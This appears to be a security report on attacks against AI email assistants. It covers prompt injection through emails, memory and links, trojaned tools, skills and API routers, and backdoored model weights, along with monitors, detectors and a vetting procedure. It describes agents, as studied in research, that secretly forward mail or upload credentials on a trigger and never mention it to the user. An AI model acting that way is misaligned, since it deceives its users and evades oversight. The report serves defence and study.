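| | Finding the user's location | High | Low |
| | Stealing details of meetings | Very high | Medium |
| | Streaming video of the user, stealing email, or spreading a worm (three scenarios) | Critical | Medium |

The evidence for the 14 is uneven. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues rely on an earlier demonstration by others. They present the worm, a message that spreads itself through stolen contacts, as an extension of the email theft.

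The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but ten of the 14 scenarios in its list are at those levels, which is 71%. The difference may come from the video attack, which the researchers carried out both by invitation and by email. Counting that attack twice gives 11 of 15, or 73%.

Each rating combines impact with likelihood. For likelihood, the researchers averaged six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, which measure how easy an attack is to mount rather than how often it succeeds. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request from the user (2), and they didn't depend on timing (3). These scores average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards is rated "very likely".

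The ratings with defences rest on the researchers' judgement that an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. These requirements lower the average to 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. If any one factor were a point higher, all six medium ratings would become high, so the ratings are too sensitive to serve as a forecast for a particular product.

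Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement for the paper, Google described the techniques as theoretical, although the researchers had recorded them working in its products. It also said that, before the findings became public, it had given all users more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injections. These changes did not close the route completely, as TechTarget's *News brief* reported in January 2026 that researchers had used calendar event descriptions to make Gemini reveal private meeting details or create deceptive events.

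### Instructions that outlast the email

ERNW's tests of Shortwave show why deleting a hostile email may not end an attack. Shortwave's assistant kept a memory of facts about the user and added it to every prompt. A single email could make the assistant save a new entry. The testers first used this to make the assistant advertise a conference in every reply. They then saved an instruction to start each conversation by opening a web page they controlled. They could give the assistant new instructions by editing that page, without sending another email.

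Saving an instruction to memory also let the attack get around a restriction on tools. Shortwave did not let the assistant open web pages while it was summarising an email, but an instruction saved in memory could make it open them later. A company that limits the tools available during a risky task should therefore check whether the assistant can save anything that it will read during a less restricted one. After an attack, investigators should examine the saved memories as well as the mailbox.

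In another test, hidden text made the assistant insist that a phishing email was legitimate and display its links as if they led to Shortwave's own site. Asking the assistant whether the email was safe would have made the employee more likely to trust it.

Shortwave did not display images in the assistant's answers, so the testers could not use the same method as EchoLeak. To steal an email, they needed the user either to click on a link or to have switched on web browsing, which was off by default. Shortwave also showed a confirmation prompt each time the assistant tried to browse, unless the user had turned that off. Heinzelmann and Port thought users would very likely enable browsing and disable the confirmation, but they give no usage data.

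ERNW reported the problems on 22 July 2025 and published them on 2 September. By then Shortwave showed users exactly what the assistant had saved to its memory and displayed the full address before opening a link. It had also strengthened the system instructions. ERNW did not retest web browsing, which Shortwave had made a paid feature.

### Controls that act too late

A security control may detect an attack too late to prevent the action. Salt Labs found this in Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. In a first test, Manus detected a hidden instruction in an email and warned its user. Salt Labs concluded that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it. The researchers then sent harmless code in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code while trying to decode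 it and issued a warning only afterwards.

Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works. The test showed that text from an email could run as code on the agent's server. TechRadar does not report that the researchers took mail or files. In an investigation of a similar product, a warning in the log would not prove that the assistant stopped in time.

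SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a 2026 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a similar problem with timing. The data security company Varonis discovered it. SearchLeak is easy to confuse with EchoLeak because their names are similar and both leaked data through an image. But according to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the SearchLeak victim had to click on a link to Microsoft's own search page. The link's address contained instructions, which Copilot treated as the user's request, making this a direct injection. The link could arrive in an email or any other message, and Copilot did not have to read the email.

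Microsoft's software was supposed to turn any image code in the answer into plain text, but it did so only once the answer was complete. By then, the browser had already requested the image. One of Microsoft's Bing services then passed the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server. Microsoft classified the flaw as critical but gave it a score of only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

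### Attacks seen in use

Security researchers carried out the attacks described so far. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but they are referring to Aim's demonstration. Evidence that criminals send injected emails is more recent and more limited. Judging it means checking whether someone sent such an email, whether an assistant followed it, and whether anyone was harmed as a result.

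In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda reported a phishing campaign aimed at both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample email that looked like internal correspondence, with the same address as sender and recipient. Its public-sector domain and trusted spam score helped it pass filters based on sender reputation. The email contained a password-protected attachment for the reader, with the password in the message, and hidden instructions that could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. A person who had ignored the email might then go back and open it.

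Barracuda's report is evidence that attackers have begun including such instructions in real phishing mail. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and neither Mascellino nor Arntz reports that any assistant obeyed the hidden text or that anyone opened the attachment because of a summary. Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add to the summary a false task telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. Mascellino presents this as a real-world example but mentions no resulting payment.

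The email security company Sublime Security found a related technique earlier in the year, according to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*. Phishing emails contained large amounts of harmless text, in one case a whole romance novel, in a font too small for people to see, apparently to make an AI spam filter judge the message safe. Sublime's Luke Wescott had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week but told IT Brew, "We did not see it work." The hidden text contained no commands and targeted the filter, not an assistant with access to the mailbox, so if it worked, it would only help an attacker get the email delivered.

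Neither Barracuda's findings nor Sublime's include a confirmed victim whose assistant followed an emailed instruction. Some victims may have gone unnoticed, because an email can include an instruction not to mention it, as Aim's did, and a payment made after a false summary could look like ordinary invoice fraud. Security companies that scan incoming mail are well placed to count attempts, but they may not see what an assistant did with a message after delivery. Perhaps only the company that runs the assistant, or its supplier, has the records that would show this.

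## Checking tools, skills and API services for trojans

Unlike an injected email, a trojaned component does not have to fool the model, because the company has already installed it and given it the access it needs. When the employee's assistant answers the supplier, the mail tool's code can add a second recipient as it sends the message, leaking the mail even though the model made no mistake.

Most prompt injection safeguards don't help against a trojan in a tool. A classifier that checks incoming mail finds nothing, because the mail contains no hostile text. An approval screen shows the arguments the model filled in, so the employee sees only the supplier's address. The application's log of tool calls also records only that address.

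Some trojans act before the model calls a tool. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes programs that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched data-stealing malware on Windows computers before the first call. Restricting which calls the model could make to these tools would not have protected users.

### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' applications, publishes an MCP server on GitHub that lets assistants send mail through the service. On 15 September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak uploaded a working copy to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to The Hacker News, version 1.0.16 followed on 17 September with a one-line change that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email, which the other recipients could not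 see, to an address the developer controlled.

The security company Koi, whose software flagged the change, called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Koi counted 15 clean versions before the change and said developers had come to trust the tool. But according to the dates in The Hacker News, all 15 appeared within about two days. The number of earlier versions is therefore poor evidence of a long track record.

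Koi asked the developer for an explanation and got none. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed would have kept leaking mail until someone removed them. Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had emailed while it was installed.

The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads of the package in total, while Koi wrote of 1,500 every week. Both can be right if nearly all the downloads fell in one week, which is plausible because Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) warned about it only 11 days after the upload. In that case, 1,500 a week was never a steady rate. The total also doesn't measure how many people used the malicious version, because it includes downloads of the clean versions, and one organisation may download a package many times, for example whenever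 an automated system rebuilds its software.

Koi estimated from the weekly download count that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumed that 20% of the downloads were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi called the estimate a guess, and it was not based on any measurement of actual mail.

ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a security listing for version 1.0.18 of the package, includes a description of it as using the "official SDK", Postmark's own programming kit. Postmark therefore probably received the extra address with the rest of each message and delivered the copy. An investigator checking a firewall log would see only ordinary connections to Postmark. The extra recipient would appear in the mail service's own log, which is where Koi told users to look.

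### Counting malicious agent skills

An agent skill can carry out the same theft through plain-English instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that instructed the model to blind-copy messages to an attacker without asking or telling the user. Because the model itself adds the recipient, the address appears in the tool call, and an approval screen could reveal it. Another skill was a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, but three added lines, out of 487, made the model run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files.

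The researchers collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container that held fake credentials, and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls. Of these candidates, 762 showed at least one warning sign. Two researchers separately reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected. The registries later removed all 157.

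Liu, Chen and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, and the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, the test missed about 80 malicious skills, half as many as it found. A further 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test. These triggers do not prove that the skills are malicious, but the true total could be much higher.

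The 157 also came from fewer than 157 attackers, because one publisher was behind 85 of them. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand using the same template, which assured users that their credentials would never be transmitted.

In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (5 February 2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk studied a different registry, ClawHub. It distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. The researchers scanned 3,984 skills with fixed rules and language-model judges, then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, about 1.9%. They did not have time to check every flagged skill, so this too is a minimum. Eight of the 76 were still available when they published.

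### Why other figures are so much higher

People often cite a much larger figure from the same Snyk report, that 13.4% of the skills had at least one issue its scanner rated critical. Two later studies show how much the share depends on what researchers count. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the registry's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp in July and August, and scored hostile intent separately from what each skill could do.

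| Source | Skills examined | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Automated verdict of "malicious" | 0.3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious content, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Automated score for hostile intent above a threshold | About 5% |
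| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical flag from a scanner | 13.4% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Serious exposure if something goes wrong | About 25% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Automated verdict of "suspicious" | 37.8% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | At least one powerful capability, such as running commands | About 70% |

The figures near the bottom mostly measure what skills could do, so the 70% could include a harmless skill that runs a script to sort the inbox. The figures near the top count skills that a person or program judged malicious.

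The percentage of malicious skills also depends on the registry and the date, because a single campaign or clean-up can change it for a whole registry. Liu, Chen and colleagues did not cover ClawHub, where attackers were uploading skills in bulk around the time of their study. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub (12%) and later raised the number to 824 as the registry grew. In early February the researcher Paul McCarty counted 386 malicious skills that all used one attacker's server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*.

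None of these shares gives the odds that a particular skill is safe, and a scanner's result is also weak evidence. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners that ClawHub uses and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills had been flagged by only one of them. The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware in files, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests.

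Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared the scanners' results with the judgement of two reviewers experienced in software security, who assessed 180 ClawHub skills without seeing those results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates may differ across the registry. Even so, they suggest that scanners miss many skills that need a closer look. Attackers can also design skills to pass the scans. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that a security firm's harmless test skill passed the checks and reached a claimed 26,000 agents.

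Other users' opinions are no substitute. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment.

### API routers

An API router stands between the application and the model provider. Companies use routers to reach several providers through one address, manage keys, or buy access more cheaply. The router's connections to the application and the provider are both encrypted, but the router decrypts each request before sending it on.

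In the employee's case, the router can read the assistant's system instructions, the request and the day's mail. It also receives the model's tool call before the application does, so it could change the supplier's address or insert new bank details into the reply. The application normally sends its OAuth token directly to Gmail, so the router may never see the token. The router does not need it, because the application would send the altered message itself.

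Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces a cryptographic check that would expose such a change. They tested 28 paid routers, bought on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers opened an account on each router, connected an isolated coding agent, ran every tool call that came back and watched the result. They also exposed planted credentials to the routers so that they could detect any later use.

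One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen routers touched the planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had exposed. Two of the routers that inserted code hid this from casual tests. One started only after it had handled 50 requests, and the other did so only when the agent was working without user approval on Rust or Go projects.

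Nine of 428 routers is 2.1%, but the sample came largely from free and informal sources, so this rate is weak evidence about established commercial services. The nine cases do show that these attacks happen. Liu, Shou and colleagues also set up badly secured decoy routers to see what an operator might receive. Strangers' traffic through them exposed 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions. Even a router whose operator means no harm can therefore leak data if it is badly secured or passes requests through a compromised service.

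An assistant is unlikely to notice an altered response. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) altered the tool calls that reached four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Without extra defences, the agents stopped none of the attacks. Lists of permitted commands and review by another model helped in some settings but did not fully prevent the attacks. An email application would have the same difficulty, since the changed recipient would still be valid.

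*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, gives a milder picture of the market. It tested 20 relays, another name for such routers, in November 2026. All offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and half charged less than the official price. Of 3,332 responses to harmless requests for code and set-up advice, none was confirmed to contain a malicious insertion. However, in the first of two test rounds, but not the second, four relays returned tool calls when the request had switched tools off. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The tests could not show whether the extra tokens came from hidden text added to the prompt or merely from different accounting.

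The two studies do not conflict. Wu and colleagues chose services that accepted cards or PayPal and had English interfaces, which excluded much of the market that Liu, Shou and colleagues had sampled. They also sent single requests and ran none of the returned commands, so they would have missed attacks triggered only by a long session or a real credential. Testing responses cannot show whether a relay stores messages or misuses keys. The risk of storage alone may be reason enough for a company to avoid relays if its prompts contain its mail.

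#### Locking the operator out

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router called AEGIS whose operator cannot read the traffic. The part that handles messages runs in an enclave, an area of a computer that even its administrator cannot inspect. The operator publishes the code, and the client builds it and records a fingerprint of the result. At the start of each session, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the running code, and the client sends nothing unless the two fingerprints match. Accounts and billing stay outside the enclave.

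The design adds about six milliseconds per request, measured with a local stand-in for the model provider. This delay is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a reply. In the researchers' tests, the design blocked every kind of router attack that Liu, Shou and colleagues had described. The trusted part is only 851 lines long, short enough to review properly.

The main drawback of AEGIS is that the operator has to install it and the client has to run a small checking program. People use routers partly to translate between providers' formats, which the enclave cannot do because it forwards messages unchanged. The operator still learns the length and timing of messages. The protection also depends on the provider and the model being honest, and it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. A company that uses only one model provider can get most of the benefit by connecting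 to that provider directly.

### A vetting procedure

The checks below start with the cheapest. A company should complete them before a component gets access to a real mailbox.

1. **Confirm the publisher.** Start from the service's own website and follow its link to the tool, instead of searching a registry by name. This would have stopped postmark-mcp at once, because Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm. The same trick has continued. OSV's *MAL 2026 5479* (2026) records a package named mcp-server-github that imitated an official server and sent details of the user's computer to an outside address during installation. Where the mail provider runs its own server, as Google does for Gmail, choosing it avoids giving another company access to the mail.

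2. **Pin the version.** The configuration should name one exact version, and do the same for any packages the tool depends on. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that MCP servers set to "latest" fetch new releases each time the agent loads. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have kept a clean copy, but one that first installed it after 17 September could have pinned the trojan. Skills are usually static files that change only when somebody updates them. Some load further instructions from the web while running, though, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such outside dependencies in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills. Pinning does not fix that content, so the company should reject these skills or keep its own copy of what they load.

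3. **Review every update.** Someone should compare each new version with the last approved one. In postmark-mcp, the comparison would have shown a single new line with an unfamiliar address in it. For a first installation, the reviewer can compare the package with the official source code, which would have exposed the same line. A skill's written instructions need as much attention as its scripts, since they contained 84.2% of the problems that Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded. The reviewer should not rely on a skill's own list of tools. Pandey and colleagues explain that this list removes approval prompts and restricts nothing, and that 59% of the skills with a list understated what they could do.

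4. **Restrict and record outbound traffic.** The component should run where it can connect only to the services it needs. This would block the "backup" script that uploaded files, and the imitation GitHub server's report to its author. It would probably have missed postmark-mcp, whose copies seem to have left through Postmark itself. If another company hosts the component, the customer cannot see its onward connections at all.

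5. **Try it in a test mailbox.** The mailbox should contain invented messages, contacts and credentials, on a computer with no real data. After sending some mail, the tester compares the recipients in each tool call with those in the mail service's log. One message sent through version 1.0.16 would have revealed the extra address. The test should run for longer than a few minutes and include sessions without user approval, given the router that waited for 50 requests and the other that acted only in unattended sessions. It still cannot rule out a trigger that nobody thought to try, a problem that also affects trojans in a model's weights.

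Steps 2 to 5 need repeating whenever the component changes. The publisher is also worth rechecking from time to time, because a genuine source can start distributing malicious code. Fu and colleagues note that in March 2026 two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, appeared on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and collected users' credentials. Confirming the publisher would not have revealed this, but a company that stayed on an earlier approved version would have avoided it.

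Popularity should carry little weight at any step. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills, waited for people to install them, then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installations, including repeat installations by the same user. The registry's owner removed the skills, but users still had to delete their own copies.

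A router run by another company is the hardest component to vet, because the customer has no code to pin or compare and cannot see where the data goes next. If the customer needs one, its application should at least reject any tool call that the current request does not permit. That would have blocked the calls that Wu and colleagues received from four relays, but it would not stop a router from changing the recipient of a permitted email.

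## Checking the model itself for trojans

A company can vet every tool and still install a trojan if the harmful behaviour is in the language model. The model might add a second recipient to the supplier's reply even though the mail contained no hostile instruction and the mail tool worked correctly. As with a malicious skill, the extra address would appear on an approval screen, but a reviewer would have no code to search for the cause. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and people cannot read these as they would a program.

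A trojaned model behaves normally until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, switches on its hidden behaviour. The trigger could be a phrase in an email, a supplier's name or a date.

### How hidden behaviour enters the weights

Developers often adapt a general model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job. Someone who can add examples can also teach the model something else. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) started with about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant carried out software tasks. They made two versions of each, one with a date before 2026 and one with a date in 2026 and an added tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. Models trained on both versions made the upload in at least 99.6% of test requests dated 2026, and in at most 0.6% of the same requests with an earlier date.

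A test without the trigger shows only the model's normal behaviour. On standard benchmarks, the trojaned models scored about the same as models trained on the clean conversations alone. They never mentioned the upload in their replies to the user, although nobody had rewarded them for hiding it. The replies in their training data came from the clean versions, which had no upload to mention. When the researchers showed the original model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. An employee therefore can't rely on an assistant's account of what it has done.

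Adding more clean data does not make the poisoned examples less effective. In 161 training runs with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, no model learned the trojan from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and models commonly learned it from about 1,000, whatever share of the data was poisoned. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, many of the models also made the upload without the trigger, which would make them easier to detect.

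An attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers sometimes collect training examples by recording a strong model as it uses websites and tools. Someone who controls one of those websites can place an injection there, and if the strong model obeys it, the next model learns from the recording to do the same. This is called environment poisoning. A company that trained its assistant on records of past sessions would face a similar risk, since anyone who emails an employee can get text into those records.

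Hidden behaviour can also arrive in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves without replacing the model. The most common kind is called LoRA. For a large table of weights in the original model, a LoRA adapter holds two narrow tables. The software multiplies these together to get a table of the original's size, then scales the result and adds it to the original. A 4,000 by 4,000 table contains 16 million numbers, but an adapter whose narrow tables are 8 numbers wide (rank 8) needs only 64,000. Adapters therefore take little computing power to train and are easy to share. A company might download one to make an open model better at business correspondence.

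Someone with access to the weights can also edit them directly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, changed seven neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers, in an eight-billion-parameter model. The model then predicted a short command of the attacker's choice in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger. The attack was less reliable on a larger model, succeeding in 51% to 84% of sessions depending on how many examples the researchers used to fit the edit. These rates come from replaying the sessions, not from agents acting freely. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had found the basic method on its own, which suggests that such attacks no longer require much specialist skill.

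### The phishing demonstration of 2023

In the earliest of these experiments to involve email, *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) loaded a trojaned adapter into LLaMA-33B, an open-weight model from Meta. They connected the model to Gmail through LangChain, a common framework for building assistants. The trigger was an ordinary request to tell somebody by email that the user would not attend a meeting. The assistant instead wrote that person a message with a link to the attacker's website, to be sent from the user's account.

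The researchers tested reworded versions of the request, since a real user would not type the exact trigger. When the poisoned examples equalled 10% of the clean training set, 45% of the responses contained the attacker's text. This rose to 63% at 30%, but the attack failed with even more poisoned examples. The researchers' new method also failed on the email task, possibly because the email tool's instructions made the prompt longer, although it worked well on other tasks.

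These figures count responses that contained certain keywords, not emails that arrived. In a companion test, where the trojan made the assistant download and run a script, 77% of responses in one setting contained the keywords but only 52% would have run. The email rates may be too high for the same reason. The attack was still cheap, because the researchers trained the adapter on a single consumer graphics card.

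### Whether further training removes a trojan

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether a company can erase hidden behaviour from a downloaded model by fine-tuning it on its own clean data. The test was part of a study of three points at which an attacker can compromise an agent: the fine-tuning data, the base model and the environment from which a developer collects examples. Their agents handled customer-service requests with tools or carried out tasks on websites, and the hidden behaviour sent private information to an outside server.

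Poisoning the data directly took few examples. In the customer-service setting, 100 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the data, produced an attack success rate of 97.13%. With 80 examples the rate was about 1%, and with 40 it was zero. SilentCall needed several hundred more, so there is no general number of poisoned examples below which a data set is safe.

For the compromised base model, the researchers trained heavily poisoned models further on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in customer service and every time on the web tasks. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a poisoned customer-service agent for completing tasks. Its task success rose from about 35% to 45%, but attack success stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. An agent that leaks a customer's details and then completes the order still earns the reward, so this training doesn't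 discourage leaking.

Attacks that poisoned the environment succeeded 100% of the time in customer service and about 92% of the time on the web. The trigger was the same injected text that had fooled the model used to collect the examples, so these attacks were partly ordinary prompt injection. Even without the poisoned training, that text worked 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web, but the training made the agents much more likely to obey it.

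The researchers also passed the poisoned training data through four guard models, which are trained to recognise harmful content. At best, a guard model caught 69% of the poisoned web examples, with no false alarms. But that would have left 372 in the data, more than the 225 at which the web attack began to work.

### Leaking stored data through ordinary tools

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained three open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, to read an assistant's memory of its user and send the contents to the attacker's server, hidden in what looked like a web search. The triggers were combinations of everyday words from a field, such as terms that people caring for a relative with dementia might use, so the user would supply the trigger without any help from the attacker.

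The trojan activated on more than 94% of the triggered requests in every configuration. With triggers of two or more words, it activated on at most 0.3% of general requests. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

The attacker's server could also return a relevant-looking search result that led the assistant to ask the user for more information. Zhang and Pei estimate that this could reveal about eight of ten personal details over five turns. They calculated this from separate success rates and assumed the user would answer every question. If the conversation has only an even chance of continuing usefully at each turn, the estimate falls to between two and three details.

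Filters on search results did not stop the leak, because the outgoing request carried the private data. The attack requires the assistant to have stored data and a way to send requests to arbitrary sites, but unlike the thefts in Willison's "lethal trifecta", it needs no hostile text from outside. The employee's assistant would meet both conditions even if every incoming email were harmless.

### Watching tool calls at run time

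An assistant's operator can check its tool calls without access to the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor to do this. A small classifier first sorts calls by how dangerous they look. For those that look most dangerous, a language model then checks the surrounding conversation to see whether the user's request justifies the call. In a test on 10,007 calls, the recommended version caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. It added an average of about half a second per call.

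Every malicious call in that test was the same credential upload, so the perfect score may not carry over to other attacks. An email to a new address often looks less suspicious by itself than a credential upload, so a monitor for the employee's assistant would depend more on the second stage. That stage would have to detect that the employee had asked for a reply only to the supplier. Even at a false positive rate of 1.73%, the monitor would flag one or two legitimate calls a day for an assistant that makes 100.

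General-purpose guards did much worse in the tests by Boisvert and colleagues. The environment-poisoning attack still succeeded every time in customer service tasks and at least 84% of the time in web tasks, whichever of two guards checked what the agents saw and did. The researchers attribute such failures to guards that judge inputs and actions separately. Sending a customer's address to a server may be part of the job or a theft, depending on what the customer asked for.

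### Comparing behaviour across models

Detectors can also learn to recognise compromised sessions from records of an agent's actions. For *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 such records from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The detectors used 51 measurements, such as the time between steps, the order of tool calls and the amount of data going in and out.

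A detector trained on one model's records was right 92.7% of the time on that model but only 49.2% of the time on the others, about the same as guessing. Normal timing, for example, varied too much between models. A detector trained on all six models and told which one had produced each record was right 90.6% of the time. A company using this method would therefore need new clean and compromised records whenever it changed models.

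In any case, this is weak evidence about trojaned weights, because Sanna simulated the attacks by putting malicious examples in the prompt and altering tools, and excluded changes to the weights from the study. The false alarms would also be hard to manage. If 1% of 10,000 daily sessions were compromised, Sanna estimates that the detector would miss about seven of the 100 and wrongly flag about 700 of the other 9,900. Nearly nine in ten alerts would be false, and the share would be higher if attacks were rarer.

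### Inspecting the weights and searching for triggers

Anyone with a model's weights can look for signs of tampering before deployment. Zeng and colleagues tried this on a mix of clean public models and models they had edited with their own method. They built a dedicated detector and also asked two commercial models to inspect the weights. Neither the detector nor the commercial models had a clean copy for comparison.

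| Inspector | Edited models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated detector | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |

The figures for the dedicated detector come from a smaller test set of 66 models. GPT-6 Astra reached no decision on almost all the clean models, so it could rarely confirm that a model was clean. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly declared 41% of the edited models clean. All the edits were of one type, and a trojan from ordinary fine-tuning might leave different traces.

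Other methods examine how fine-tuning changed a model. Boisvert and colleagues tested one that checks whether the model's activity during a task follows the directions in which fine-tuning moved its weights. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks, because they differed from the data used to define normal activity. In SilentCall, the weights of the trojaned models moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as those of models trained only on clean data. This comparison requires training a clean model with the same recipe, which is realistic for a site that distributes models but not for most of its users. A dishonest publisher could also misstate the recipe.

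An attacker who knows about a scan may be able to avoid it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses only a model's weights and found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary trojans in two small models. When the attacker adapted the training to hide from the scan, the method found none of 16 trojans. In the eight models where the attacker had filled the scanned weights with noise, the trojan still worked every time.

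Some methods run the model to try to recover its trigger. One from Microsoft, called Trigger in the Haystack, looks for training examples that the model has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 trojaned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the method may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the method's first step on a model whose trigger was a topic and tone, not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger.

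Pallakonda and colleagues had some success with a simpler probe. They made the models' output much more random and gave them ordinary requests without the trigger. At the highest setting, the trojaned models made the hidden upload 2% to 4% of the time, while the clean ones never did. But the researchers knew which call to look for. Someone testing an unfamiliar mail model would have to decide which of many odd outputs mattered.

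### Whether anyone has found one in use

There appears to be no public report of a trojaned model or adapter in a deployed mail assistant. All the attacks described here were researchers' experiments. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. On its recommendation, they checked a platform for reported vulnerabilities and found no trojaned adapters there. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which Mithril Security uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face, also as a demonstration. The model stated one chosen falsehood but otherwise performed normally on standard tests.

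Trojaned packages and routers, by contrast, have been confirmed outside the laboratory. Trojaned models may actually be rarer, since a malicious package is easier to make. They would also be harder to notice, because the model passes its tests, the harmful act need not appear in its replies, and the logs may contain no hostile text.

### How much this matters to different users

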